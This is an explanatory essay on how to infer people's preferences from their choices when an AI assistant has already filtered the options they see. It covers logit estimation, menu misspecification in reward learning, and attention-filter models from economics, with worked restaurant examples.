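# Learning preferences from choices made on menus an AI has already filtered

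## What a filtered menu is and why a choice from it is hard to read

A filtered menu is the set of options left for a person to choose from after software has removed most of a larger set. Search engines and online shops have produced such menus for decades. AI assistants now do so in conversation, where a handful of options has to represent hundreds, and their operators often treat a person's pick as evidence of what that person likes. Economists have inferred preferences from choices since the 1930s, but the standard theory assumes that the person looked over everything on offer. It is hard to tell how much a pick shows about a person's preferences when an AI system has chosen the menu, perhaps using that person's earlier picks.

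A woman who wants dinner in a city with six hundred restaurants asks an assistant for suggestions. It offers five, and she books the second on the list, a ramen bar. She picked it over four others at most, and over only one if she stopped reading after the second entry, so her choice doesn't show that she prefers it to the other 599 restaurants in the city.

Google's Ask Maps follows this pattern at a much larger scale. *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* describes it as a conversational feature that draws on information about more than 300 million places and personalises its results using, among other things, the places a user has searched for or saved. In one of Google's examples, a user wants a cosy spot with a table for four at seven, and Ask Maps "already knows you like vegan restaurants" and finds convenient places with vegan options. 9to5Google (2026) reported that by August 2026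 the feature could also help order a takeaway. It looked for open restaurants along the user's route and took saved places and dietary needs into account before the user selected one. If a user had once saved three vegan cafés for a visiting friend, the shortlist might well suit the friend rather than the user.

OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* acknowledges the same risk. It explains that if a user has mentioned disliking clowns, ChatGPT may leave clown costumes out when the user asks for goofy dog costumes, even though the user might have been open to them. The user can ask for an adjustment, but has little reason to if they never see a clown costume. Whichever costume they buy, the purchase is no evidence of whether they would have wanted a clown one.

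All of this can happen without a manipulative operator. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) models an assistant whose only objective is to help the user, and that assistant still keeps its menu short. Each extra option raises the expected quality of the best one on the list but also takes the user some effort to inspect. Past some length, the effort outweighs the gain.

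### From the full menu to the next filter

The full menu is everything the person could have chosen if the software had removed nothing, which here means the six hundred restaurants. The filter is the AI procedure that selects which of them she sees, and the shown menu is the five on her screen. The consideration set is the options she weighs out of those five, and she makes her choice from it. A learner, usually another part of the same operator's system, then infers something about her preferences from that choice. The operator updates the filter using what the learner inferred, so the next shown menu depends on her last choice. This cycle is the retraining loop.

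The term "consideration set" comes from marketing research. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, trace it to a 1977 paper by Wright and Barbour. People keep these sets small because recalling and evaluating alternatives takes effort, and *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) describes language models as doing part of this work for consumers by returning a few brands. Some writers therefore call the assistant's shortlist the consideration set, as *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) does. It is safer to distinguish the shortlist from the consideration set, because the person narrows the menu again after the software does, and an operator can log the software's narrowing much more easily than the person's.

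*Personalizing Airbnb search by learning from the guest journey*, by Zha, Tan and colleagues, describes a model that scores listings for a guest's next search using up to seven years of the guest's bookings, reviews and cancellations, plus the last 21 days of listing views. Views make up 97.8% of all the events, and the authors acknowledge that a view may reflect real intent or idle browsing. Airbnb updates its summary of each active guest daily. Guests presumably find many of the listings they view through Airbnb's own search results, so a good part of the model's evidence about a guest comes from menus that an earlier ranking arranged.

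### Who can see what

Different parties see different stretches of this chain, and a method of inference that suits one of them may be useless to another.

| Link | The person choosing | The operator | An outside analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full menu | Seldom | The catalogue or index it searched | Sometimes, from public listings |
| Filter | No | Yes, at least as code | Only by sending test queries |
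| Shown menu | Yes | Yes, if it logs what appeared on screen | Only if the operator shares the log |
| Consideration set | Roughly | No, though clicks and scrolling give hints | No |
| Choice | Yes | Yes, if it happens in the operator's app | Often, for example from sales records |
| Inference and retraining | No | Yes | No |

Good public logs of the menus users were shown are rare. Eide, Frigessi and colleagues (2021) released one from FINN.no, a large Norwegian marketplace, in *FINN.no Slates Dataset*. It covers 37.4 million interactions over 30 days and lists every item displayed as far down as the user scrolled, along with the item the user clicked, if any. Users clicked nothing in 76.3% of the original interactions, which a log of clicks alone would have missed. Eide and colleagues released the data because most recommender models, lacking such a log, assumed that users had been shown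 every item in the marketplace. *Impression-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023) found only four public datasets that link users to the items they were shown, and one of them omits some of the items its recommender displayed.

A log of what was on the screen still doesn't record what the user paid attention to. *RecGaze* (2025), which released its own eye-tracking data, found no earlier recommender dataset that recorded where users looked. Even gaze is an imperfect measure of what a user considered, since a person can look at a restaurant's name without weighing it as a place to eat.

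An outside party may not know that a filter was involved. Iannelli and Ai (2026), who work for a vendor in this market, matched panel members' conversations with AI assistants to the same people's browsing at twenty large retailers in *Straight to the Product*. When an answer named a specific product, on days when the shopper then opened a product page at the store in question, 44% viewed a product from their own answer, compared with 1.5% for a matched answer that someone else had received. Yet after answers that recommended a store or a product, 89% of visits carried no sign of the assistant's link, and 54% followed an ordinary web search. The study is observational and covers only visits, not purchases. Still, it suggests that an analyst with the store's records could see a shopper arrive from a search engine, take the store's catalogue as the menu, and miss the shortlist the shopper had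 already settled on.

*AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* points out that a retailer cannot observe the shortlists in real conversations, but it can query the same AI system with product sets and customer profiles of its own choosing and model how the system ranks them. This is only a partial remedy, because it shows the filter's general behaviour but not which five restaurants a particular user saw on a particular evening.

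### Revealed preference and its hidden assumption

In the classical theory, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938, picking x when y is also available reveals that a person prefers x to y. Samuelson wanted to define preference by choice, without referring to mental states, but economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The more common view treats preference as a ranking in the person's mind and choice as evidence of it. This view matters for filtered menus because a choice can be misleading evidence of what a person prefers.

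Choices can reveal a ranking only if they are consistent. The minimum requirement is the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a person who picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available. Masatlioglu and colleagues give an equivalent condition when the analyst knows her choice from every possible menu. Every set S of options must contain a best member x*, such that whenever x* is available and her choice falls within S, she chooses x*. When S = {x, y}, this reduces to the weak axiom as first stated.

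Filtered data rarely include every possible menu, and the weak axiom is too weak when menus are missing. Suppose an assistant shows only pairs, and the diner picks ramen over pizza, pizza over the bistro, and the bistro over ramen. No pair contradicts another, so her choices satisfy the weak axiom, yet no ranking fits all three. An analyst with so few menus needs the strong axiom, which *Supplement to Preferences* (Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff, 2022) states for this situation. It requires that a diner who picks x when y is available, and elsewhere picks y when z is available, never picks z when x is available.

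Both axioms rest on a further assumption, that she considered every available option. Add one more observation to the diner's record: from a list of all three restaurants she picks ramen. Now she violates the weak axiom outright, because she took ramen with the bistro on the list and took the bistro with ramen on the list. Under full consideration she has no stable preferences. If she sometimes overlooks things, at least two rankings fit everything she did. She may like the bistro best, then ramen, then pizza, and have missed the bistro on the list of three and again when it appeared beside the pizzeria. Or she may like ramen best, then pizza, then the bistro, and have missed the ramen bar once, when it appeared beside the bistro. (The example is Masatlioglu and colleagues', with restaurants in place of letters.)

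If an analyst places no limit on what a person may have overlooked, her choice reveals nothing about her preferences, because she may have ignored everything except what she chose. Emenuga (2023), in *Filtering Down to Size*, notes that the analyst can conclude only that the chosen option was in the consideration set, and can conclude nothing about an unchosen option without an assumption about how people come to consider things. One such assumption is the attention filter, under which removing an option the person didn't consider doesn't change what she considers.

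Consistent choices don't necessarily reflect the chooser's own preferences, either. If a diner always takes the first restaurant on the list, and an assistant always orders the list by its own fixed score, her choices will satisfy the weak axiom, but the ranking an analyst recovers from them will be the assistant's.

### Choices as probabilities

The axioms above concern one person who chooses the same way every time. Real people don't always choose consistently, and operators pool the choices of many users, so most learners work with probabilities.

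The logit model is the simplest of these. Each option a has a positive weight w(a), and the chance of picking a from a menu M is

P(a | M) = w(a) / (sum of the weights of all options on M).

Suppose a neighbourhood has a pizzeria with weight 2 and two very similar ramen bars, North and South, with weight 1 each. When all three are on the menu, the pizzeria gets 50% of the choices and each ramen bar gets 25%. If the filter removes South, the pizzeria gets 2/3 and North gets 1/3.

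A random utility model describes a population in which people rank options differently and each person picks their highest-ranked option on the menu. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) defines the model without any formula for utility. If everyone faces the same menu, the share who pick an option is the share who rank it above everything else on that menu. The logit model is a special case in which each option has a weight and the weights generate the rankings. The first-place option is drawn with probability proportional to its weight, then the second-place option is drawn the same way from those left, and so on. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* uses this construction for the assistant, which draws a random ranking of products and displays the top few.

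The table compares two populations that could live in the neighbourhood. In one, everyone whose first choice is a ramen bar has the other ramen bar as their second choice. In the other, the logit weights 2, 1 and 1 determine the rankings.

| Ranking, best to worst | Loyal ramen eaters | Logit population |
|---|---|---|
| Pizzeria, North, South | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Pizzeria, South, North | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| North, South, pizzeria | 1/4 | 1/12 |
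| North, pizzeria, South | 0 | 1/6 |
| South, North, pizzeria | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| South, pizzeria, North | 0 | 1/6 |

When all three restaurants are on the menu, the two populations can't be told apart, because in both 50% choose the pizzeria, 25% North and 25% South. If South is removed, the loyal ramen eaters who chose it move to North, whose share rises to 50%. In the logit population, two thirds of South's customers go to the pizzeria, and North's share rises to only 33%.

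The logit model has to behave this way because it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives. The ratio between the chances of choosing a and choosing b is w(a)/w(b) on every menu that contains both, whatever else is on it. If this property held and people considered everything they saw, the removed options would not affect these ratios, and the learner could estimate relative weights from whichever menus the filter produced. The property tends to fail when options resemble each other. Suppose a filter shows the loyal ramen eaters only one ramen bar at a time beside the pizzeria. The learner sees an even split each time, gives all three restaurants equal weight, and predicts that each would get a third of the choices from the full menu, when the pizzeria would in fact get half.

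### Three questions for the learner

Even if the operator has a complete log of shown menus and choices, the learner has to work out which of the shown options each person considered. The log doesn't directly record this, and as in the diner's case, different assumptions about what she considered can reverse the inferred ranking of the same two restaurants.

It also has to account for who was shown which menu. The comparison between menus with and without South assumed that the same mix of people saw both. Wang calls this assumption the "hidden RCT" (randomised controlled trial) in the theory of random choice, because analysts compare menus as if they had been assigned at random. An assistant that shows vegan places to users it takes to be vegan breaks the assumption by design. The resulting bias, called choice set confounding, can arise even when the menus are fully recorded and everyone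 considers every option on them.

The operator has the most control over what the learner does with its answer. The operator can count a removed option as rejected or as unobserved, and can decide whether the result shapes the next menu. Often the next menu follows almost at once. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a tool that lets users mark suggested products "Not interested" or "More like this" while the search is still running, and adapts the rest of its research to those marks.

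## What goes wrong when the learner assumes the wrong menu

If an operator treats the restaurants its filter removed as restaurants the diner rejected, it is assuming that she chose from the full menu. In a logit model, the learner looks for the set of weights that makes the choices in its records most probable. It calculates the probability of each choice by dividing the weight of the chosen option by the summed weights of all the options on the menu it believes the person faced, then multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood. Assuming the wrong menu affects only the denominator, which here would wrongly include the restaurants the filter removed.

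### An example with three restaurants

Suppose restaurants A, B and C have true weights 4, 2 and 1. The filter shows only two menus, {A, B} and {B, C}, 300 times each, to the same mix of people, who consider everything on the screen. A should get 2/3 of the choices from {A, B}, and B should get 2/3 of the choices from {B, C}.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choices from {A, B} | 200 | 100 | not shown |
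| Expected choices from {B, C} | not shown | 200 | 100 |
| All choices | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| Estimated weights, assuming the full menu | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Estimated weights, using the shown menus | 4 | 2 | 1 |

With a, b and c as the candidate weights, the two likelihoods are

Full menu: a^200 · b^300 · c^100 / (a + b + c)^600

Shown menus: a^200 · b^300 · c^100 / [(a + b)^300 · (b + c)^300]

The two likelihoods have identical numerators. The full-menu likelihood is largest when the weights are proportional to the total choices, which gives 2:3:1 and ranks B above A. The shown-menu likelihood is largest when the weights predict the right number of wins on each menu. A wins 200 of 300 choices against B, so a must be twice b, and C wins 100 of 300 against B, so b must be twice c. That gives 4:2:1, the true weights.

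B ranks first in the full-menu estimate because it was on the screen 600 times and A only 300. Even with 600,000 choices from the same two menus, the learner would still estimate weights of 2:3:1, only with more confidence. The operator couldn't detect the error from the totals, since those weights predict exactly the observed 200, 300 and 100. The operator would have to break the results down by menu to see that the model predicts A will win 40% of the choices from {A, B} when A actually wins 67%.

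The wrong ranking also depends on how often the filter shows each menu. If it showed {A, B} 90 times and {B, C} 510 times, the expected number of choices would be 60 for A, 370 for B and 170 for C. The full-menu learner would then rank A last, even though A is the best restaurant and nobody's preferences had changed.

People seem to make a related mistake about each other. *Choice Context Matters* (Misbach, 2026) reports research from Vanderbilt University in which observers largely ignored that a choice from a few options is weaker evidence of preference than a choice from many.

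### A wrong answer and no answer

If there is also a restaurant D that the filter never shows, the full-menu learner counts 600 chances to pick D and no picks, so it estimates D's weight as zero. The usual calculation could give 95% confidence that D's share of choices from the full menu is below about 0.5%, even though D might be the best restaurant in the city.

D's weight doesn't appear in the shown-menu likelihood, so every possible value fits the data equally well. The learner can't estimate the weight from these data, but the operator can discover this by checking which options the filter has shown.

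*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) treats each piece of feedback as data plus an assumption about how the data relate to what the person wants. The full-menu learner's assumption is false, and more data of the same kind will only make it more confident in a wrong answer. The shown-menu learner makes a sound assumption but lacks data, which a menu offering both D and a familiar restaurant would supply.

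### Which options the learner can compare

A and C never appeared together, but the shown-menu learner still found that A has four times C's weight because B appeared with both. A has twice B's weight, and B has twice C's.

The learner can compare two options that never appear together if a chain of menus of any length links them, with each menu sharing an option with the next. If the filter shows only {A, B} and {C, D}, no chain links the two pairs. If A beats B two to one and C beats D two to one, weights of 2, 1, 2 and 1 for A, B, C and D fit the results, but so do weights of 2, 1, 200 and 100, so the learner can't tell how either option in one pair compares with those in the other. *Learning Rich Rankings* (2023) gives a bound on the error of logit estimates that depends on how well the menus link the options, and the bound becomes meaningless once the options fall into separate groups.

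With a limited number of choices, the links also have to run in both directions. An arrow runs from one option to another if someone picked the second from a menu that also held the first. The likelihood has a single best set of positive weights only if every option can be reached from every other by following arrows. If all 300 people who see {B, C} pick B, no arrow leads to C, and the likelihood keeps rising as C's weight shrinks towards zero. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, credit this condition to Ford (1957) for choices between pairs, and *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* (2023) states it for menus of any size.

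Many estimators add a penalty that prevents weights from diverging in this way. Li and Xu (2026) point out in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* that the size of the estimate then depends mainly on the strength of the penalty. An operator would see an ordinary-looking score for C, although the data showed only that the score was low. A penalised score for D would have even less support from the data.

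A path between two options can also contain too few comparisons to give a precise estimate. Han and colleagues study choices between pairs and treat the comparisons as wires in an electrical network, where each extra comparison of the same two options lowers the resistance between them. Their error bound for any two options grows with the resistance between them and includes a term for how well connected the whole network is. Resistances along a path add up, so one rarely shown menu can make the estimate imprecise. In the three-restaurant example, a standard 95% interval for the ratio of A's weight to C's runs from about 2.8 to 5.6. If the filter had shown {B, C} only 30 times, the interval would run from about 1.8 to 8.9, and showing {A, B} more often would barely narrow it. Han and colleagues also prove that the estimates converge even when comparisons are spread very unevenly, provided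 every pair has some minimum chance of being compared. That minimum can fall as the number of options grows.

All of this relies on the logit model's independence of irrelevant alternatives. B can link A to C only if the ratios learned on small menus also hold on larger ones, and they didn't for the loyal ramen eaters. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) compares the logit with a model that allows tastes for different options to be correlated, using a dataset of sushi preferences. The logit's best two-item menu was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna. The correlated model replaced one of the tunas with sea urchin, which tended to appeal to people who cared less for tuna, so more people had a sushi they ranked highly to choose from.

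### What shared features add

A learner can sometimes compare options that no path connects, if it describes them by features and estimates a weight for each feature. Li and Xu work out exactly when this is possible and illustrate it with four options and two features. In a restaurant version of their example, each restaurant may be vegan and may have a terrace. A restaurant with neither feature has weight 1, being vegan multiplies the weight by v, and having a terrace multiplies it by t.

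The filter shows only two menus. One pairs the plain restaurant with a vegan restaurant that has a terrace, and the vegan one wins 6 to 1. The other pairs a vegan restaurant without a terrace with a terrace restaurant that isn't vegan, and the vegan one wins 3 to 2. If being vegan multiplies a restaurant's odds of being chosen by v and having a terrace multiplies them by t, then v × t = 6 and v / t = 1.5, so v = 3 and t = 2. The learner can conclude that a vegan restaurant without a terrace would beat the plain one 3 to 1, although no menu or chain of menus links them.

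Li and Xu's general condition uses a matrix with one column for each connected group of options and one for each feature. When nothing else restricts the feature weights, the matrix's rank must equal its number of columns. In effect, the options within each menu must differ in enough ways for the learner to separate the effects of all the features. If the filter had shown only the menu with the plain restaurant, the learner could have inferred that v × t = 6 but nothing about v or t alone.

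The learner can therefore estimate the weight of a restaurant the filter has never shown, as long as all of that restaurant's features varied across the menus it did show. This wouldn't have helped with OpenAI's clown costumes, because the learner can't estimate a weight for that feature from menus that never include it. Features also leave out some things that affect choices, such as an unusually good cook. Li and Xu describe a model that gives each option its own score in addition to its features, but a learner using that model needs connected menus again.

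The same issue arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and developers train the language model to score higher. The usual reward model is a logit for two options, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that such data can identify only differences between rewards. Almost every pair of prompt and answer is unique, so the reward model has to rely on features that answers share. *ResponseRank* (2025) cautions that when raters compare answers within a domain such as code but never across domains, the data don't support comparing rewards between domains.

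### Estimating from part of the menu

A learner may have good reason to leave options out of the denominator. In 1978, summing over every home in a city for every buyer was impractical, and McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* showed how to estimate a logit model from a subset of the options. In that setting, the buyer chooses from the full menu. For each recorded choice, the analyst then draws a smaller set of homes, using a rule that may depend on the chosen home, and discards any case where the set leaves that home out.

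The rule for drawing sets must satisfy what McFadden calls the positive conditioning property. If the analyst might draw a set after the buyer chooses one option, the analyst must also have some chance of drawing it after the buyer chooses any other option in that set. The analyst then multiplies each option's weight by the probability of drawing that set had the buyer chosen that option. With this correction, the estimates approach the true values as the data grow.

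The correction for sampling of alternatives drops out if the probability of drawing the set is the same whichever option in it the person chose. McFadden calls this the uniform conditioning property. In *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, Guevara (2026) gives an example in which an analyst keeps the chosen option and draws two of the other nine at random. The chance of drawing a given set of three is then 1/36, whichever of the three the person chose. *Revisiting McFadden's correction factor for sampling of alternatives* (2021) reports that using subsets loses the least information under uniform conditioning with a constant sampling probability.

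Suppose 700 people choose from the full menu {A, B, C], with 400 picking A, 200 B and 100 C. The analyst pairs every choice of A or C with B, and pairs each choice of B with A or C at random. The set {A, B} then contains 400 choices of A and 100 of B, so A appears to have four times B's weight. But the analyst always draws {A, B} after a choice of A and only half the time after a choice of B. Multiplying B's weight by 1/2 in the likelihood corrects for this and restores the true ratio of 2 to 1.

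In McFadden's result, the analyst reduces the menu after the person has chosen from all of it. A filter reduces it beforehand, so the result doesn't justify ignoring what the filter removed. This mistake is easy to make when a system learns by comparing each chosen item with a few random items from the catalogue. In the filtered example, pairing every choice with one of the other two restaurants at random would produce about 100 choices of A and 150 of B on the pair {A, B}. The learner would again arrive at the wrong ratio of 2:3:1, though with less computation. It should draw its random items from the shown menu instead. Even then, the logit estimates are right only if the filter didn't pick the menu to suit tastes that the model leaves out.

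In Guevara's simulation, a thousand people each considered 10 options out of 100. When the learner assumed they had considered all 100, its estimate of the relative importance of two attributes was 32% too high on average. When it used the true sets of 10, the average error was 0.77%.

Guevara also tests using each person's past choices as a stand-in menu when the true sets are unavailable. *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"* (2022) had already corrected an earlier claim that any subset of the true set would do, since past choices also require a correction. Guevara proves that the correction can be left out as the numbers of people and past choices both grow, if each person's choice probabilities stay the same across occasions. In a simulation with five past choices per person and fixed attributes, the average error was 4.6%, too small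 to distinguish from zero. When attributes changed between occasions, the estimate was 13% too low. An assistant that draws up a new shortlist for every request is likely to break Guevara's condition of stable choice probabilities, because the menu keeps changing.

### Which wrong menus do the most harm

In reward learning, an AI system uses people's behavior to infer a reward function, which scores how good each outcome is. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) introduced the problem of the wrong menu to this field. In its example, a shopper notices only the more expensive of two packs of peanuts, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared both packs will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

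Like the logit learner, Freedman and colleagues' robot gives each option a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by the total weight of the assumed menu. It starts with a range of possible reward functions and uses each choice to update how likely each one is. Freedman and colleagues classify the robot's errors with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the person's actual menu includes the best option from the two menus combined, and B if only the assumed menu does. The number is 1 if the assumed menu contains only part of the actual menu, 2 if it contains all of the actual menu plus other options, and 3 if each menu has options the other lacks. There is no class B1, because an assumed menu that lies wholly within the actual one can't contain a better option.

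The researchers tested the classes on simulated 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated person demonstrated the best path on her menu, and the robot had to infer how much she cared about lava and about each extra step. For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of actual and assumed menus in each of four grids, for a total of 24 trials. They ran the inference with both menus and measured regret, the true reward the robot lost by planning with the assumed menu instead of the actual one. Regret is negative when the wrong menu happens to lead to a better plan.

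| Class | Best option on the actual menu? | Assumed menu | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too small | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Yes | Too large | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Yes | Overlapping | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | No | Too large | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | No | Overlapping | 2.059 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong menu often made no difference to the robot's plan. It also affected the robot's uncertainty. Classes A1 and A3 tended to make the robot overconfident, while A2 and B2 tended to make it underconfident.

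A1 and A2 are the same mismatch with the actual and assumed menus swapped. If the person would pick the same path from either menu, the swap turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero when this condition holds for every pair of menus and both orders are equally likely. For a learner that always assumes the full menu, losses and gains may not cancel, because its assumed menu is never too small.

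The learner's errors belong to A2 when the filter has kept the best option and to B2 when the filter has removed it. In the three-restaurant example, choices from {A, B} fall into A2 and choices from {B, C} into B2. The ranking is wrong because of {B, C}, where the learner counts 200 choices of B as wins over A, which wasn't on the menu. If the filter had shown {A, B} and {A, C} 300 times each, every error would have been A2. With expected totals of 440 for A, 100 for B and 60 for C, the learner would have got the order right but given A 4.4 times B's weight instead of twice.

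B3 can mislead the robot most, because it is the only class in which the chosen path can be the worst one on the assumed menu. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the person has two bad paths and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot's menu omits the worse path and includes several better ones, so the robot infers that she prefers long paths through lava. An analyst could make a similar mistake by using an old catalogue that lacks the worse product a shopper turned down and lists better ones the assistant never showed her.

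The largest regret in B3 was 24.7, against 1.6 in B2. A few extreme trials pull up the B3 average of 2.059, so that figure is less reliable than the explanation of how B3 goes wrong. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random menus aren't realistic, and added a fifth grid in which the person considers only paths that end at the goal. The robot wrongly assumed that she had also considered one path that stopped short of the goal and avoided the lava, and that was enough to produce a regret of 0.666.

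They suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a large menu, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. That is sensible for a robot guessing which paths a person could have demonstrated, but it is poor advice for an operator that has a log of the menus it showed, especially if the filter often removes the best option.

### What later work on reward learning has added

Much of the later work states the menu explicitly but takes it as given. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines choice sets for six kinds of feedback. For a comparison, the choice set is the two recorded behaviours being compared, and for a demonstration it is every behaviour possible in the environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) likewise uses two options for a comparison and two for an emergency stop, but for demonstrations it normalises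 over all the actions available at each step. The system knows which two behaviours it displayed for comparison. Its choice set for demonstrations is much closer to assuming the full menu, since people may be unable to perform most of the possible behaviours or may never think of them.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns that reward inference can be very brittle when the assumed model of human behaviour is wrong. It describes earlier work that learned the behaviour model from cases where the rewards were already known. An operator could try the same with its filter, but would need some users whose preferences it had learned by other means.

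*Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) comes closest to the problem of filtered menus. It notes that a comparison between two items enters the data only if the person had both available, came across both or considered both, and that search, recommendations, stockouts and promotions all affect whether this happens. A learner that ignores this selection mistakes exposure for taste, as the full-menu learner did when it ranked B above A. The paper's remedy starts with a yes-or-no variable for each person and pair of items, which records whether the person could have compared the two. A log of the menus shown can rule out pairs that never appeared on the same menu, but not pairs in which the person overlooked one item.

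## What choices reveal when it is unknown which options were considered

A learner that places no limit on what a person may have overlooked can fit any ranking to her choices, even the reverse of her true one. It needs a rule limiting how the set of options she considers can change from one menu to the next. Economists have proposed several such rules, and two of them lead to opposite conclusions from the same pair of choices.

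### Attention filters

Masatlioglu and colleagues write Γ(S) for the options a person considers from a menu S. If S − x is the same menu with x removed, Γ is an attention filter when

Γ(S − x) = Γ(S) for every x on the menu that is not in Γ(S).

Removing an option she wasn't considering doesn't change her consideration set. The definition doesn't specify how she forms that set, but there are two reasons to expect the condition to hold. Someone who doesn't know that a restaurant exists won't notice when it closes. And someone who deliberately keeps her search short has no reason to consider another restaurant when one she had already ruled out closes, because she could have considered it before. The second argument fails if she learns something from the menu, for instance if a closure makes her wonder about the other restaurants on the street.

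Under this condition, a change of choice can reveal a preference. The diner in the earlier example picked the ramen bar from a list that also had the pizzeria and the bistro, but picked the bistro when the pizzeria was removed. If she hadn't been considering the pizzeria, removing it would have left her consideration set unchanged, and she would have picked the ramen bar again. So she was considering the pizzeria when she picked the ramen bar, which means she prefers ramen to pizza. The two rankings that fitted her full record both put ramen above pizza, though they differ in where they place the bistro.

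If a person picks x from a menu but picks something else once y is removed, she prefers x to y. These comparisons can be chained, so if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that choices reveal no other preferences under this model. Take any ranking that agrees with the chained comparisons, and suppose that on each menu she considered her pick and everything ranked below it. Her pick is then the best option she considered. Anything she ignored ranks above her pick. Removing it can't have changed her choice, because the comparisons would then have ranked it below her pick. Her consideration set therefore stays the same too, as the definition requires. Since any such ranking fits her choices, they don't determine the order of two options that the comparisons don't rank.

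The same reasoning can also show which options she overlooked. If her choices reveal that she prefers x to y, and she picks y from a menu that includes x, she didn't consider x on that occasion. This matters to a restaurant owner with few customers, who would want to know whether people dislike the food or haven't noticed the place.

The weak axiom requires every set S of options to have a best member x*, which she picks whenever x* is available and her choice falls within S. To fit this model, the axiom is weakened to apply only when removing x* from the menu would change her choice, because otherwise the analyst doesn't know whether she considered x*. If an analyst knows her choice from every possible menu, those choices satisfy the weakened axiom exactly when some ranking and some attention filter could have produced them. An equivalent test is whether the comparisons contain no cycles.

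A diner would fail it by making the following choices. She picks the ramen bar from a list with the pizzeria and the bistro, but switches to the bistro when the pizzeria closes. From another list, she picks the pizzeria over the ramen bar and a taqueria, but switches to the taqueria when the ramen bar closes. The first switch reveals that she prefers the ramen bar to the pizzeria, and the second reveals the reverse.

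A record of her choices can contradict the model only if there are at least four restaurants. With three, only the full list can produce a comparison, and she makes just one choice from it. *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) cites a proof that the model can explain 37.5% of all possible choice patterns on four options. An analyst testing the model therefore needs many options and menus.

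The model allows someone other than the chooser to do the filtering. In one of Masatlioglu and colleagues' examples, a supermarket decides what a customer sees. She ranks four products, from best to worst, as t, x, z, y, but she visits only the first aisle, which holds two products. The shop always puts y and z in that aisle when it has them. The boxes of x and y are too big to share an aisle, and t goes in the first aisle only if there is space left.

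| Products in stock | First aisle | She buys |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z, t | y, z | z |
| x, z, t | x, z | x |
| x, t | x, t | t |

When y sells out, she switches from z to x, so she prefers z to y. When z sells out too, she switches from x to t, so she prefers x to z. Together, these correctly imply that she prefers x to y, even though she never buys x while the shop has y. An analyst who looked only at which of the two she buys when both are in stock would wrongly conclude that she prefers y to x. Masatlioglu and colleagues raise this objection to the welfare criterion of the economists Bernheim and Rangel.

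### One pair of choices, three assumptions

The ramen bar is x, the bistro is y and the pizzeria is z. The diner picks x from {x, y, z} and y from {x, y}.

As before, an attention filter implies that she considered z and prefers x to z. But we still can't tell whether she prefers x or y, because she may have missed y on the longer list or x on the shorter one.

Marketing researchers have often observed that adding a decoy few people would buy shifts some shoppers from one existing product to another. They call this the attraction effect. An attention filter can explain the shift without any change in taste. A shopper may like product x best but notice it only when the decoy z is beside it.

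In *When more is less*, Lleras, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2017) study people who end up worse off because they have too many options to consider. They assume that options compete for attention, so a shopper who notices a product on a crowded shelf will still notice it after other products are removed. Formally, if x is in Γ(T) and S is a subset of T that contains x, then x is in Γ(S). A rule with this property is a competition filter, and Emenuga calls the property a "large-to-small" condition.

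The diner picked x from {x, y, z}, so she considered it there. If her consideration sets follow a competition filter, she also considered x on {x, y}. She picked y, the bistro, from that shorter list, so she prefers it to x. On this account, she did not consider the bistro on the longer list. Only one of the two rankings that fitted her full record remains, with the bistro first, then ramen, then pizza.

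When a rule is both an attention filter and a competition filter, both conclusions hold, and the two choices reveal the complete ranking y, x, z. Carpentiere and Petralia reach the same ranking with a narrower model, in which a person ignores an option whenever the menu includes another that takes less effort to consider. In this model, the diner would have ignored the bistro because the pizzeria took less effort to consider.

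In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) study the case where an AI agent makes the choice. The agent receives a menu S, interprets it as a set I(S), and picks its favourite from that set. I(S) may omit options on the menu or include options that aren't on it. In their example, a user asks for the most interesting paper on political polarisation in the economics literature, and the agent recommends one from the *Annual Review of Political Science* because it interprets "economics" too broadly.

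They assume only that the interpretation is monotone, meaning that if T contains everything in S, then I(T) contains everything in I(S). An agent may misunderstand both "economics" and "social science" as long as its idea of social science includes everything in its idea of economics. Emenuga studies the same property for people's consideration sets and notes that it rules out choice overload, because adding options to a menu never removes another from consideration.

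Suppose such an agent makes the two choices. It picks y from {x, y}, so y is in I({x, y}) and therefore also in I({x, y, z}). It picks x from {x, y, z}, so it ranks x above y.

| Assumption | Who chooses | What must have been under consideration | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention filter | The diner | z, on the longer list | x is better than z |
| Competition filter | The diner | x, on the shorter list | y is better than x |
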